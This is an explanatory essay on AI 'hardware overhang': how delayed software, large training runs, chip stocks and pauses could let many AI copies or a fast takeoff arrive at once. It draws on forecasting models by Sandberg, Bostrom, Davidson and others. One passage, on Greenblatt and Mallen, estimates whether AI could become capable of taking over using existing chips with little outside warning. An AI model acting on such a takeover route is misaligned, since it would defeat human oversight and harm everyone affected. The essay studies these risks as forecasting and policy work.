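6. Therefore early AI should take off at about the pace of hardware growth, while late AI should take off suddenly.

Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth.

The evidence for a software limit was that computers had become a billion times more powerful since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Better hardware had clearly helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often seemed to help more. Sandberg suspected that AI needed rare insights and sequential experiments, so 10,000 people working for one year would probably achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten. If so, more money or faster chips would do little to speed up software progress.

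### How many copies could run?

Suppose that compute per dollar doubles every two years, and that a project can afford exactly one human-level AI on the day the hardware becomes good enough. If the software arrives T years later, the same budget can run

number of copies = 2<sup>T/2</sup>

The table shows how many copies the project can run after delays of different lengths, assuming that its budget and software stay the same. The number doubles five times in ten years, to 32 copies, and ten times in twenty years, to 1,024.

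| Years since the hardware became good enough | Software ready immediately | Software 10 years late | Software 20 years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 32,768 | 32,768 |

After twenty years, the project can run 1,024 copies of the AI regardless of when the software arrived. But if the software was ready at the start, people have had two decades to live with one AI, then two, then four, and to learn from whatever went wrong. If it arrives in year 20, they go from none to 1,024 at once. A pause that stops AI development but not chip-making could cause a similar jump.

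The number of copies depends heavily on the growth rate. If compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a ten-year delay would give about 58 copies and a twenty-year delay about 3,300.

The owner could also use the hardware to run fewer AIs faster. If a single AI could use all the hardware in the example with a twenty-year delay, it would do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. Salamon (2011) pointed out that an AI might run far above human speed as soon as someone finished its software. At the time, most AI researchers reportedly thought software was the bottleneck. Salamon and Muehlhauser (2012) explain the idea at greater length.

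Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) introduced this idea to a wider readership as "computing overhang" in *Why We Need Friendly AI*. They imagined AIs copying themselves across the world's computers and quickly outnumbering people. That would take far more hardware than the one project in the example would have. On its fixed budget, the project would need 33 doublings, or 66 years, to run eight billion copies, so the AIs could outnumber people quickly only if they got access to many other people's machines.

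### Why a sudden arrival would be dangerous

Sandberg feared that a late breakthrough would come after a long period of disappointing results, when most people had stopped expecting one. Society would be unprepared, and researchers would have little time to make the AIs docile. The first project to succeed would also have a large advantage, which would tempt every project to compromise on safety.

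Being first would matter more after a long software delay because the leader could run more copies of its AI. In the hardware-limited case, a project with a one-year lead has a single AI worker for that year. After a twenty-year software delay, by the copies calculation, it would get about a thousand person-years of work from its AIs before its rival has any. That would make a month of extra testing much harder to justify to anyone who thinks a competitor is close behind.

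Sandberg thought that if software seemed to be holding AI back, it might be important to prepare institutions for a late breakthrough. Researchers would have to recognise the risk, and there would have to be incentives to limit the spread of the technology and prevent arms races. He also considered slowing Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. He was pessimistic about all of this, because few people will maintain expensive protections against something they don't expect, and he doubted that anyone would want to slow Moore's law.

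Another possibility was to develop the software sooner, before so much spare hardware accumulated. Sandberg doubted that this would be easy to do directly, since others would already have done it. But people might be able to speed up brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer. He hoped that hardware would be the bottleneck for emulation, so that the first emulations would be expensive and few. The research might also produce insights that let people build AI earlier, which he considered relatively good because there would be less spare hardware. However, if scientists could scan a brain long before they knew how to turn the scan into a working model, hardware would keep improving and emulations would have an overhang too.

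Nick Bostrom discussed both ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary for an online reading group, he concluded that faster hardware progress was probably bad on balance, because it would bring AI sooner and let people build it by brute force, with less understanding. A larger overhang would also leave less opportunity to respond during takeoff, make it harder to limit how much hardware an AI could access, and give small and possibly careless projects a better chance. The main point in favour of faster hardware progress was that a faster takeoff makes a "singleton", a single power that can make decisions for the whole world, more likely.

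Bostrom was less sure about promoting brain emulation. Emulation would probably reduce the risk from the first transition to machine intelligence, but the research could also lead to AI that copies some of the brain's methods without copying any person's values. A world of emulations might still face a second transition, to AI, which he expected to be less explosive because the emulations would already be numerous and fast.

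### Would developers leave the hardware idle?

An overhang for copies can only build up if spare hardware is of little use for building human-level AI until the software is finished. In an earlier chapter, Bostrom argued that the speed of progress depends on the effort people put in divided by the difficulty of making the system smarter. Extra hardware could make the system easier to improve, because a project might grow a hundredfold or more just by buying machines. But one participant in *Superintelligence 6*, the same group's discussion of that chapter, was surprised that a project would not already be using a lot of hardware if it was cheap and helpful.

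The objection is strong wherever hardware can substitute for software. If a less efficient program can reach human level by using a thousand times as much compute, someone with plenty of hardware can build human-level AI without waiting for a more efficient program. That AI will arrive earlier and be expensive to run, so there will be few copies. Developers already spend enormous sums on chips for systems that fall short of human level, which is evidence that some substitution is possible.

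Another participant replied that the right algorithm might be so different from existing methods that it doesn't work at all until it is complete. They admitted that this only shifts the problem to explaining why an incomplete version wouldn't work.

The size of the last improvement limits the overhang. Suppose the best methods need 100 times more hardware than the richest project can afford. If a single discovery cuts the requirement by a factor of 1,024, the project can run ten copies at once. Now suppose the same total gain comes from five discoveries over several years, each of which cuts the requirement to a quarter. The fourth brings AI within the budget, with enough hardware for two copies, and the fifth raises the number to ten. If hardware doesn't grow between discoveries, the number of copies at arrival can't exceed the factor by which the latest discovery cut the requirement. A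 jump from no copies to 1,024 therefore needs a final discovery that cuts the requirement by a factor of more than a thousand.

Bostrom thought a single last insight might complete a system when everything else was ready. A reading-group participant called this conceivable but rare for large projects, and saw no reason for it to be more common in AI. A more recent large gain in efficiency also came from several discoveries. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1. DeepSeek combined a more compact way of handling attention, a design that splits the model into specialised parts, and training with less precise numbers. These figures are for the computation used to train a model, not to run one, but even the full elevenfold reduction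 is far short of a thousandfold one.

Software may also be unlikely to fall twenty years behind hardware, because better hardware helps people find better software. *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, suggests that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, most of which are hard to explore until computers improve. Shulman himself later wrote that several kinds of evidence, including experiments that run old and new software on old and new hardware, tend to indicate that hardware has contributed more to AI's progress than software has. That fits poorly with a long period in which chips keep improving but AI hardly does.

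### Modern chess on old hardware

Chess offers a way to measure how much more past hardware could have done with better software. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. More than twenty years later, an experimenter tested how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software.

The software was Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016. The experimenter simulated older computers by limiting how many positions it could examine, using published speed tests to match each limit to the computers of a given year. He or she then rated the program at each speed from ten thousand simulated games against slower versions of itself and older programs. Kasparov's level was about 2,850 on the Elo scale of chess strength. Stockfish reached it at the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor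 that went on sale in 1994. At the speed of a good 1997 home computer, it scored about 3,000.

The experimenter estimated the overhang at two to three orders of magnitude in compute, or just over ten years of hardware progress. If all the improvements in chess software since Deep Blue had arrived together in 1997, hardware that could run one champion-level program could have run a hundred to a thousand. But the ratings of the best home-computer programs rose in a fairly straight line, because programmers found the improvements one after another. So a large overhang can exist in hindsight without causing a jump.

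The experiment also doesn't show how much overhang exists now. One reader pointed out that it shows there was an overhang when IBM built Deep Blue, but future chess programs may have little left to gain. There was never an overhang for adding binary numbers, because the first method a reasonably smart person would think of is already close to the best possible. Nobody knows whether general intelligence is more like chess at the time of Deep Blue or like addition.

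The experiment also has technical limits. It gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which almost no 486 had. The results also depend on the kind of program. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on old processors. The reverse test, running a 1990s program on a modern computer, would show how much of the improvement came from hardware alone. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports finding no such test in one large ratings list.

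### How much does extra hardware help?

The same experiment shows how much stronger a fixed program becomes as its hardware improves. Speeds are in millions of instructions per second.

| Speed | Elo rating | Points gained from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 2,219 | 309 |
| 68 | 2,831 | 160 |
| 1,092 | 3,181 | 56 |
| 139,814 | 3,407 | 32 |

A program that gains 309 Elo points from faster hardware should score about 86% against its slower version, while a gain of 32 points should raise its score to only 55%. Giving a program near Kasparov's level 1,024 times as much compute adds 544 points, enough to score about 96% against the original. So a twenty-year hardware overhang would turn a champion-level program into one that a champion could hardly ever beat, even though each doubling helped less than the one before.

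It is unknown whether human-level AI would improve in this way. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) notes that the answer depends partly on how one measures performance. It supposes, for example, that each doubling of hardware adds 20 IQ points. Growth would seem slow when measured in IQ points, but an AI only 20 points above the smartest human might solve problems that thousands of scientists have failed to solve.

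Carl Shulman points out in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman*, that running more copies of an AI avoids the problem of making a single AI smarter, since each copy can do a different job. For separate tasks such as answering legal letters, output should grow nearly in proportion to the number of copies. The gain is probably smaller for research, because AI researchers also need compute for their experiments, which extra copies don't provide.

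Economists can represent this with a formula in which researchers and compute only partly replace each other:

speed of progress = (½ × researchers<sup>ρ</sup> + ½ × compute<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Both inputs are measured as multiples of their present amounts, and a negative ρ means that a shortage of one limits what the other can contribute. With ρ = −0.2 and compute for experiments unchanged, 32 times as many researchers make progress 4.2 times as fast, and 1,024 times as many make it 10.5 times as fast. Even an unlimited number of researchers would make it only 32 times as fast. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the same ρ and gives a similar limit of about 30. If the formula is right, most of the extra copies in a large overhang contribute little to research. But progress at 10.5 times the usual speed would fit a decade of software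 advances into less than a year.

### Sudden early AI and gradual late AI

Shulman and Sandberg expected early AI to take off slowly because it would have to wait for better hardware. That may be wrong if AI can improve its own software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how automated researchers might find better designs and training methods that make AI much more capable on existing chips. An AI that at first uses all the available hardware could create its own overhang, because every gain in efficiency frees hardware for more copies.

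*Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that intelligence probably has thresholds. Intelligence rose from chimpanzee level to human level gradually from one generation to the next, but quickly by the standards of evolution. Even an AI that needed a significant fraction of the world's computing power might cross such a threshold and become smart enough to discover new algorithms. In that case, building AI early, while hardware is scarce, would not ensure a slow takeoff.

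Late AI might also take off gradually if it turns out to need far more hardware than people expected. Sandberg (2014) found cases of this in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, which generated 100,000 possible futures, each with random dates for three requirements: enough affordable computing power, a way to scan a brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Emulation arrives when all three are ready. Among the futures in which it arrives, the median date was 2064.

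Sandberg then calculated how many emulations a million dollars could run at that time. If hardware came last, the number was always between a thousandth and one, because he assumed that the first project would spend between a million and a billion dollars on a single emulation. If scanning or neuroscience came last, the number was often below a thousand but could reach billions. The largest numbers came from futures in which the brain was unexpectedly simple to simulate and the breakthrough came late, and Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them.

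In Sandberg's model, hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the simulated futures, and these tended to have later arrival dates than the others. This is the opposite of the pattern he and Shulman had described in 2010. The reversal arose partly because Sandberg assumed that serious work on scanning would start within 30 years, and partly because in some futures computers only just became powerful enough, after a very long wait. When he used a different set of historical data on computing power, hardware came last in only 32% of futures. The percentages mostly reflect his own guesses, but the model shows that we can't predict how sudden the arrival will be from its date alone.

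Which requirement is missing also affects how much warning people get. If only hardware is missing, scientists can emulate the brains of smaller animals first, and everyone can see that human brain emulations will follow once computers are powerful enough. If neuroscience is missing, the breakthrough may come after decades without visible progress, when hardly anyone is still paying attention to the field.

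## Does the overhang argument hold for AI trained with large amounts of compute?

Shulman and Sandberg pictured human-level AI as a program that someone would eventually work out how to write, while chips got cheaper. Developers have instead made AI more capable by giving a fairly simple learning method enormous amounts of text and compute, and the model picks up abilities that nobody programmed. In their 2025 report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson give the example of GPT-3, which was basically a larger version of GPT-2 but could hold a conversation and write working code, whereas GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text.

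Developers who train AI with large amounts of compute want new hardware as soon as they can get it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about ten-thousandfold in all. Hardware and software have advanced together, and it looks unlikely that chips will improve for twenty years while AI does not. That removes much of the overhang in the 2010 argument. But large training runs produce another overhang, because training a model takes far more compute than running it.

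### The chips that trained a model can run it

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and writing takes about 2. A cluster of chips can therefore write about three tokens in the time it needs to train on one.

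Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. In the next 90 days, the same chips can write about 45 trillion tokens, or 5.8 million a second. If each copy writes 10 tokens a second, roughly three times as fast as a person talks, the cluster can run some 580,000 copies. In general:

number of copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (seconds of training × tokens per second for each copy)

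The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model costs more both to train and to run.

This developer trained the model as soon as it had enough chips, so it had no idle hardware. Shulman and Sandberg expected the first human-level AI to be expensive and rare in this case. Yet the developer can run more than half a million copies the day after training ends. The compute used for training could have run a single copy for over 140,000 years. So if human-level AI comes out of a large training run, an early date doesn't mean that there will be few copies at first.

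The calculation leaves out several things, most of which would lower the number. Chips usually run less efficiently when a model is generating text than when it is training, because they spend much of the time fetching parameters from memory. AI workers also have to read documents and code, and long texts take extra compute. A model may need to write pages of reasoning to do what a person does with a moment's thought. The developer will also want some chips for serving customers and training the next model. But the calculation covers only one cluster, and a large developer may have several. Even if these corrections together cut the number a hundredfold, the developer would still have 5,800 AI workers running around the clock.

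The number of copies also depends on how much compute it takes to train AGI. If developers split extra compute evenly between larger models and more training text, a run with 100 times the compute uses ten times as many tokens. If that run also takes 90 days, the cluster can run ten times as many copies, or 5.8 million. So if developers had to wait longer for enough hardware to train AGI, more copies would arrive at once, even if developers had used all their chips in the meantime.

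### AI that improves AI on the same chips

A developer with that many AI workers would probably put a lot of them on AI research. If each improved model does better research than the last, and progress keeps accelerating without new chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework, from 2023, modelled takeoff more broadly. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), it covered all the inputs to AI progress, including spending on compute, research on better chips and the help that AI gives before it can do the whole job. In the model, a better chip design took about a year to enter production and then months or years more to make up much of the world's stock, so hardware responded slowly. The later work leaves out new hardware and covers only what software could do alone.

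Eth and Davidson estimate that software improvements halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every six months, a compromise between eight months for training language models and four for the cost of running them. Once AI research is automated, each improvement adds research labour but also uses up one of the easier ideas. Economists combine these two effects in a number called *r*, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research input doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. Eth and Davidson compared past software gains with the growth in the number of researchers and concluded that *r* is probably above 1.

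Davidson and Houlden put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. In their model:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2<sup>p(1/r − 1)</sup>

In the model, p is smaller the more researchers get in each other's way and the more their progress depends on compute for experiments, which doesn't grow. The model also assumes that research immediately speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, when AI takes it over. The median speed-up would shorten the first doubling from six months to about 23 days.

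The table uses p = 0.5, chosen only for illustration. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this gain equals three years of ordinary AI progress.

| *r* | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.7 years | 16.5 years |
| 0.8 | 50 days | 11 months |
| 1.0 | 23 days | 7.5 months |
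| 1.2 | 14 days | 6 months |
| 3.6 | 2 days | 3 months |

With an *r* of 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the one before, so there is no explosion in the strict sense. AI still makes three years of progress in less than one. Most of that progress comes from the initial eightfold speed-up, which the developer gets because it already has enough chips to run a huge number of AI researchers.

The full model also has a ceiling, because software can't become infinitely efficient. Davidson and Houlden guess that this ceiling is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the efficiency of the first AI that can automate AI research. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would fit into one year, about a 20% chance that more than ten years would, and a 40% chance that three years would fit into four months. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put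 much faith in the exact figures. The model assumes that nobody slows the work down to understand what the AIs are doing or check that it is safe.

Limited compute for experiments could slow all this down, and so could the months it may take to train each new generation from scratch. Eth and Davidson think there are plausible ways round both, since better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs. But Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency.

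In experiments on algorithms from 2012 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues found that new algorithms save proportionally more compute in larger training runs (*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*). Some of the past gains that Eth and Davidson extrapolate may therefore have depended on compute growing at the same time. If the number of chips were fixed, the same amount of research might achieve less.

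### Why the existing stock of chips matters

A software intelligence explosion needs no new hardware, but it would probably go faster if it began with more chips, because the number of chips determines how many AI researchers can work at once and how many experiments they can run.

Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers, discuss this in a post on whether AI could become powerful enough to take over before it has greatly expanded chip production. In a reply under the post, one of them guessed that AI researchers would work about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which gives the formula

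research speed ∝ compute<sup>0.4</sup> × labour<sup>0.6</sup>

The reply raises the number of parallel workers to the power of 0.7, because ten times as many people get less than ten times as much done. Under this adjustment, they get about five times as much done. If AI does the research, a developer with ten times as many chips as another has ten times the compute for experiments and can run ten times as many AI workers. Its research then goes 10<sup>0.4</sup> × 5<sup>0.6</sup>, or about 6.6, times as fast according to the formula, so it makes a year's worth of the smaller developer's progress in about 55 days.

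This is how hardware that accumulated before AGI could make takeoff faster, even if no more is added afterwards. In this formula, labour and compute substitute for each other more easily than in the previous section's formula, which gave a limit of about 30. But that limit applied when only the number of researchers grew, whereas here the compute for experiments grows with it.

Existing chip factories can also be an overhang. When Greenblatt and Mallen wrote, AI chips took up only about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the leading chipmaker, so AI companies could buy several times as many by outbidding phone makers, without any new factories. If AIs that dominate top human experts exist before 2040, Greenblatt and Mallen think there is about a 75% chance that developers could get from there to AI capable of taking over without first using AI to raise chip production more than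 tenfold above its trend, and about a 60% chance that they would.

Expanding chip production would take time and be easy to notice. It would involve ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips, and probably the Dutch government, so more people could influence what happened next. A takeoff using existing chips and factories might give the outside world much less warning.

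One commenter thought the estimates were too high, because past AI progress had come from better hardware, more spending and better algorithms together, and saw no reason for algorithms to start improving much faster than the other two. The respondent gave roughly even odds that software alone could sustain an explosion. The answer depends largely on how much of the past improvement in algorithms came from researchers' ideas and how much came from the growing compute they had for experiments.

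### Does a later arrival make takeoff faster or slower?

Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz argued in 2023, along the same lines as Shulman and Sandberg, that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AI comes soon, partly because there is plausibly less spare compute now than there will be later. Forethought instead predicts, in its 2026 note on timelines, that takeoff will probably be slower if AI comes later.

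One reason it gives is that AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips and expanding chip production. Developers can use a better algorithm within days, while a new chip factory takes years. Forethought expects AI to automate the faster kinds of improvement earlier, so an early takeoff would come mostly from better software. If no takeoff has happened by the 2040s, software improvements alone were probably not enough, and takeoff is more likely to depend on building chip factories.

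Forethought's other reason is that difficulty tends to persist. If each small improvement in AI takes more time and money than people expected, AGI will come later, and the improvements after it will take longer too.

Both sides could be right about the effect they describe. Hadshar and Lintz are concerned with what happens to the stock of chips during a wait, and Forethought with what a long wait would reveal about the problem. An invented example shows how the effects combine. Suppose that the amount of AI research done each year, counting both labour and compute, doubles every two years. If the amount done in 2027 is one unit, all the research up to then adds up to about 2.9 units. Suppose also that getting from AGI to superintelligence takes as much research as everything before AGI, and that research goes eight times as fast once AI does it.

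| | Research per year just before AGI | Research needed after AGI | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in 2027 | 1 | 2.9 | 4 months |
| AGI in 2037, because every step was harder | 32 | 92 | 4 months |
| AGI in 2037, because one idea was missing | 32 | 2.9 | 4 days |
| AGI in 2037, because every step was harder and research stopped growing in 2027 | 1 | 12.9 | 19 months |

If every step is harder and research capacity keeps growing at the same rate, the two effects cancel exactly, and takeoff lasts as long as it would have without the delay. The world in 2037 has 32 times as much research capacity, but also 32 times as much research left to do. Takeoff is faster after a delay, as the overhang argument predicts, if the delay has a single cause that disappears when AGI arrives. In the table, a missing idea delays AGI by ten years while everything else grows, and takeoff then lasts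 four days. Takeoff is slower after a delay, as Forethought predicts, if resources stop growing during the wait, or if difficulty increases more for the steps after AGI than for the steps before it.

As in Sandberg's model of brain emulation, we can infer little about how fast takeoff will be from the date of AGI alone. If everyone on Earth slept through the next twenty years, AGI would come twenty years later but takeoff would be just as fast, because neither chips nor ideas would have advanced. So someone who expects late AGI can't infer takeoff speed without specifying what will cause the delay.

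Several kinds of evidence could help to show which of these cases is closest to reality:

- **How progress responds to resources.** If models keep getting better with more compute and many modest discoveries, a single missing idea is probably not the obstacle. If they stop improving despite much larger training runs, it could be.
- **Whether chip production keeps growing.** A stock market crash that halted data centre construction would leave less hardware waiting for late AI than a decade of booming investment without a breakthrough.
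- **How much AI speeds up research before it can do all of it.** *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers work 1.6 times as fast with AI but that overall progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. If that figure rises steadily over several years, the world will get more warning than if it jumps from 1.2 to 8.
- **What developers do with their chips.** Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reports on how much AI research AI itself performs and on how companies allocate compute. Outsiders could then see how much hardware a company could move from serving customers to research.

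### Chips and algorithms in 2026

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, so spending on chips must have risen by nearly 70% a year. The cost of training frontier models has risen even faster, about 3.5-fold a year. If chip sales kept growing at the present rate for five more years, the industry would sell almost a hundred times as much computing power each quarter as it does now. Someone who found a missing idea then could use it on a much larger stock of chips than exists today.

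Algorithms may be advancing faster still. According to Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress*, almost all the evidence suggests that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80% of AI progress to algorithms.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief scientist wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities, although compute is still perhaps the most important resource for research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Kaplan's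 colleague Sam McCandlish added that progress may speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

That is a small amount of compute by the standards of today's data centres. The largest one known to Epoch AI is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If the chips achieve 40% of that, the data centre does 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second and would take just under two days to do 10<sup>26</sup>. In 90 days, it could do a training run nearly fifty times as large.

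By the same arithmetic, Colossus 2 could run about 27 million copies of a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. Even if generating text is ten times less efficient than the rule of thumb implies, it could run about 2.7 million. Nobody knows whether AGI will need more compute than the Claude models of 2026, but if it doesn't, the hardware to run it in large numbers may already exist.

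The comparison exaggerates what any one company has to spare. Colossus 2 doesn't belong to Anthropic, and developers need most of their chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and customers. Anthropic's statement also covers only "most" of its models. One reader notes, in a reply under backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's most powerful models having used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But a company can move chips from serving customers to a larger training run much faster than it can build a data centre. If we measure overhang by how quickly the largest runs could grow, there may be a considerable overhang for training as well as for copies, even though few chips sit idle.

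### Has software progress already sped up?

OpenAI has published data that could be an early sign of AI accelerating AI research. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text before it practises particular tasks. This is usually measured by pretraining loss, which falls as predictions improve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

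The factor of seven is uncertain. METR's range is four to ten, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but thinks it is possible because the code sample is small.

Pretraining loss also reflects only part of what makes a model capable. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because of training after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, yet scored lower on the index, at 137 against 149. Broader measures of capability have accelerated less than improvements in loss, so they don't support the conclusion that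 AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

There is also a more ordinary explanation for the break in the trend. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, said the model of about March 2026 brought together two years of research. After fixing its problems, the company could have applied all the improvements it had found in the meantime and then done several larger runs on chips it already had. This fits Mowshowitz's reading of the graph, in which pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved enormously by GPT-6.2.

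If gw is right, OpenAI went through a small version of what Shulman and Sandberg described. One obstacle held pretraining back while hardware and ideas accumulated, and progress was sudden once that obstacle was gone. The ideas matter as much as the hardware. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a company can also stockpile algorithmic progress that it has discovered but not yet used. A developer with stockpiles of both can advance faster than its hardware alone would suggest.

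The cause of Anthropic's progress is open to a similar dispute. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. People credited AI coding agents for the speed-up at Anthropic but not for the one at OpenAI, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Perhaps Anthropic's speed-up came later because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative, and researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain how to interpret it.

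The next year of data should help distinguish these explanations. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its loss should soon fall more slowly again, at a pace set by new chips and new ideas. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the loss should keep falling at the new rate or faster, even in months when the company gets few new chips.

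## Would pausing AI development cause a sudden leap afterwards?

A ban on large training runs could let chips improve for years while AI does not, a situation that Shulman and Sandberg feared would arise by accident. Once the ban ended, developers could use all the new hardware at once, and AI might advance as far in a few months as it otherwise would have in several years. Researchers would then have little time to study each new level of capability before the next one arrived.

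The AI researcher Nora Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would lead to a sudden leap when it ended. Most proposals would stop developers from training more capable models but let chipmakers keep improving graphics chips, which have many other uses. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar bought in such chips doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from fast takeoffs. In a slow takeoff, each system is only modestly more powerful than the last, so researchers have time to notice faults and can use older, well-tested systems to help correct them.

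Lifting the pause gradually would help, but Belrose points out that the hardware available for training would still improve faster than normal. If regulators released a 16-fold backlog evenly over five years while chips improved another fourfold, the hardware developers are allowed to use would improve 64-fold, or 2.3-fold a year instead of the usual 1.3-fold. Belrose also doubts that governments would manage such a careful schedule.

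### Altman's case for starting early

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used similar reasoning in February 2023 to defend building AGI soon. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which was reposted on the Alignment Forum, argues that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought it would be safest for AGI to arrive soon and for takeoff to be slow. He argued that an early arrival would probably make it easier for developers to coordinate and would leave "less of a compute overhang" to speed up later progress.

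In this argument, hurrying makes sense only if it lengthens takeoff enough to make up for the lost preparation time. If takeoff would be equally slow either way, late AGI is better, because people get the same time during takeoff and more time before it. For example, someone who brings AGI forward by two years to make takeoff six months longer must believe that a month with nearly human-level AI is worth more than four months of earlier preparation.

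One reader on the Alignment Forum thought that short timelines might be good for coordination, but only if the companies involved were trying hard to coordinate. The reader thought OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had shortened timelines and made coordination worse.

A year after the post, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* (2024) argues that this contradicts the case for hurrying, which assumed that takeoff would be slow because chips were scarce. Even 1% of that sum would nearly have doubled the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. A commenter on the article quotes Zvi Mowshowitz as writing that the plan invalidated the entire justification for OpenAI's strategy. Altman did not raise $7 trillion, but the article's writer later noted on LessWrong that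 OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025.

Some participants in that discussion defended building more chips. They argued that if every new chip goes straight into an AI data centre, developers find out what each increase in compute does before they make the next one. They said it would be far more dangerous for cheap hardware to pile up while nobody is building advanced AI. Another participant replied that the way to avoid having huge numbers of chips when AGI arrives is not to make them.

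That defence applies to an overhang in training, but not to an overhang in how many copies of the first AGI can be run, because a larger stock of chips can run more copies even if no chip was ever idle.

The argument for continuing AI development is still part of the 2026 debate. According to *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, the policy writer Anton Leicht lists today's minimal compute overhang among the signs that AI development is going well. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt AI and resume later in a worse position, but he considers choosing a slower pace a different and more promising idea. Few chips sit idle, but the capacity of Colossus 2 suggests that the largest training runs could still grow quickly.

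### What a leap would require

*Cruxes for overhang* (Zach Stein-Perlman, AI Impacts, 2023) explains that a pause leads to a leap only if either the restriction ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and progress can then catch up with where it would have been. If the restriction never ends, it doesn't matter how far developers could go without it. If it ends but they can only resume at the old speed, a three-year pause delays progress by three years.

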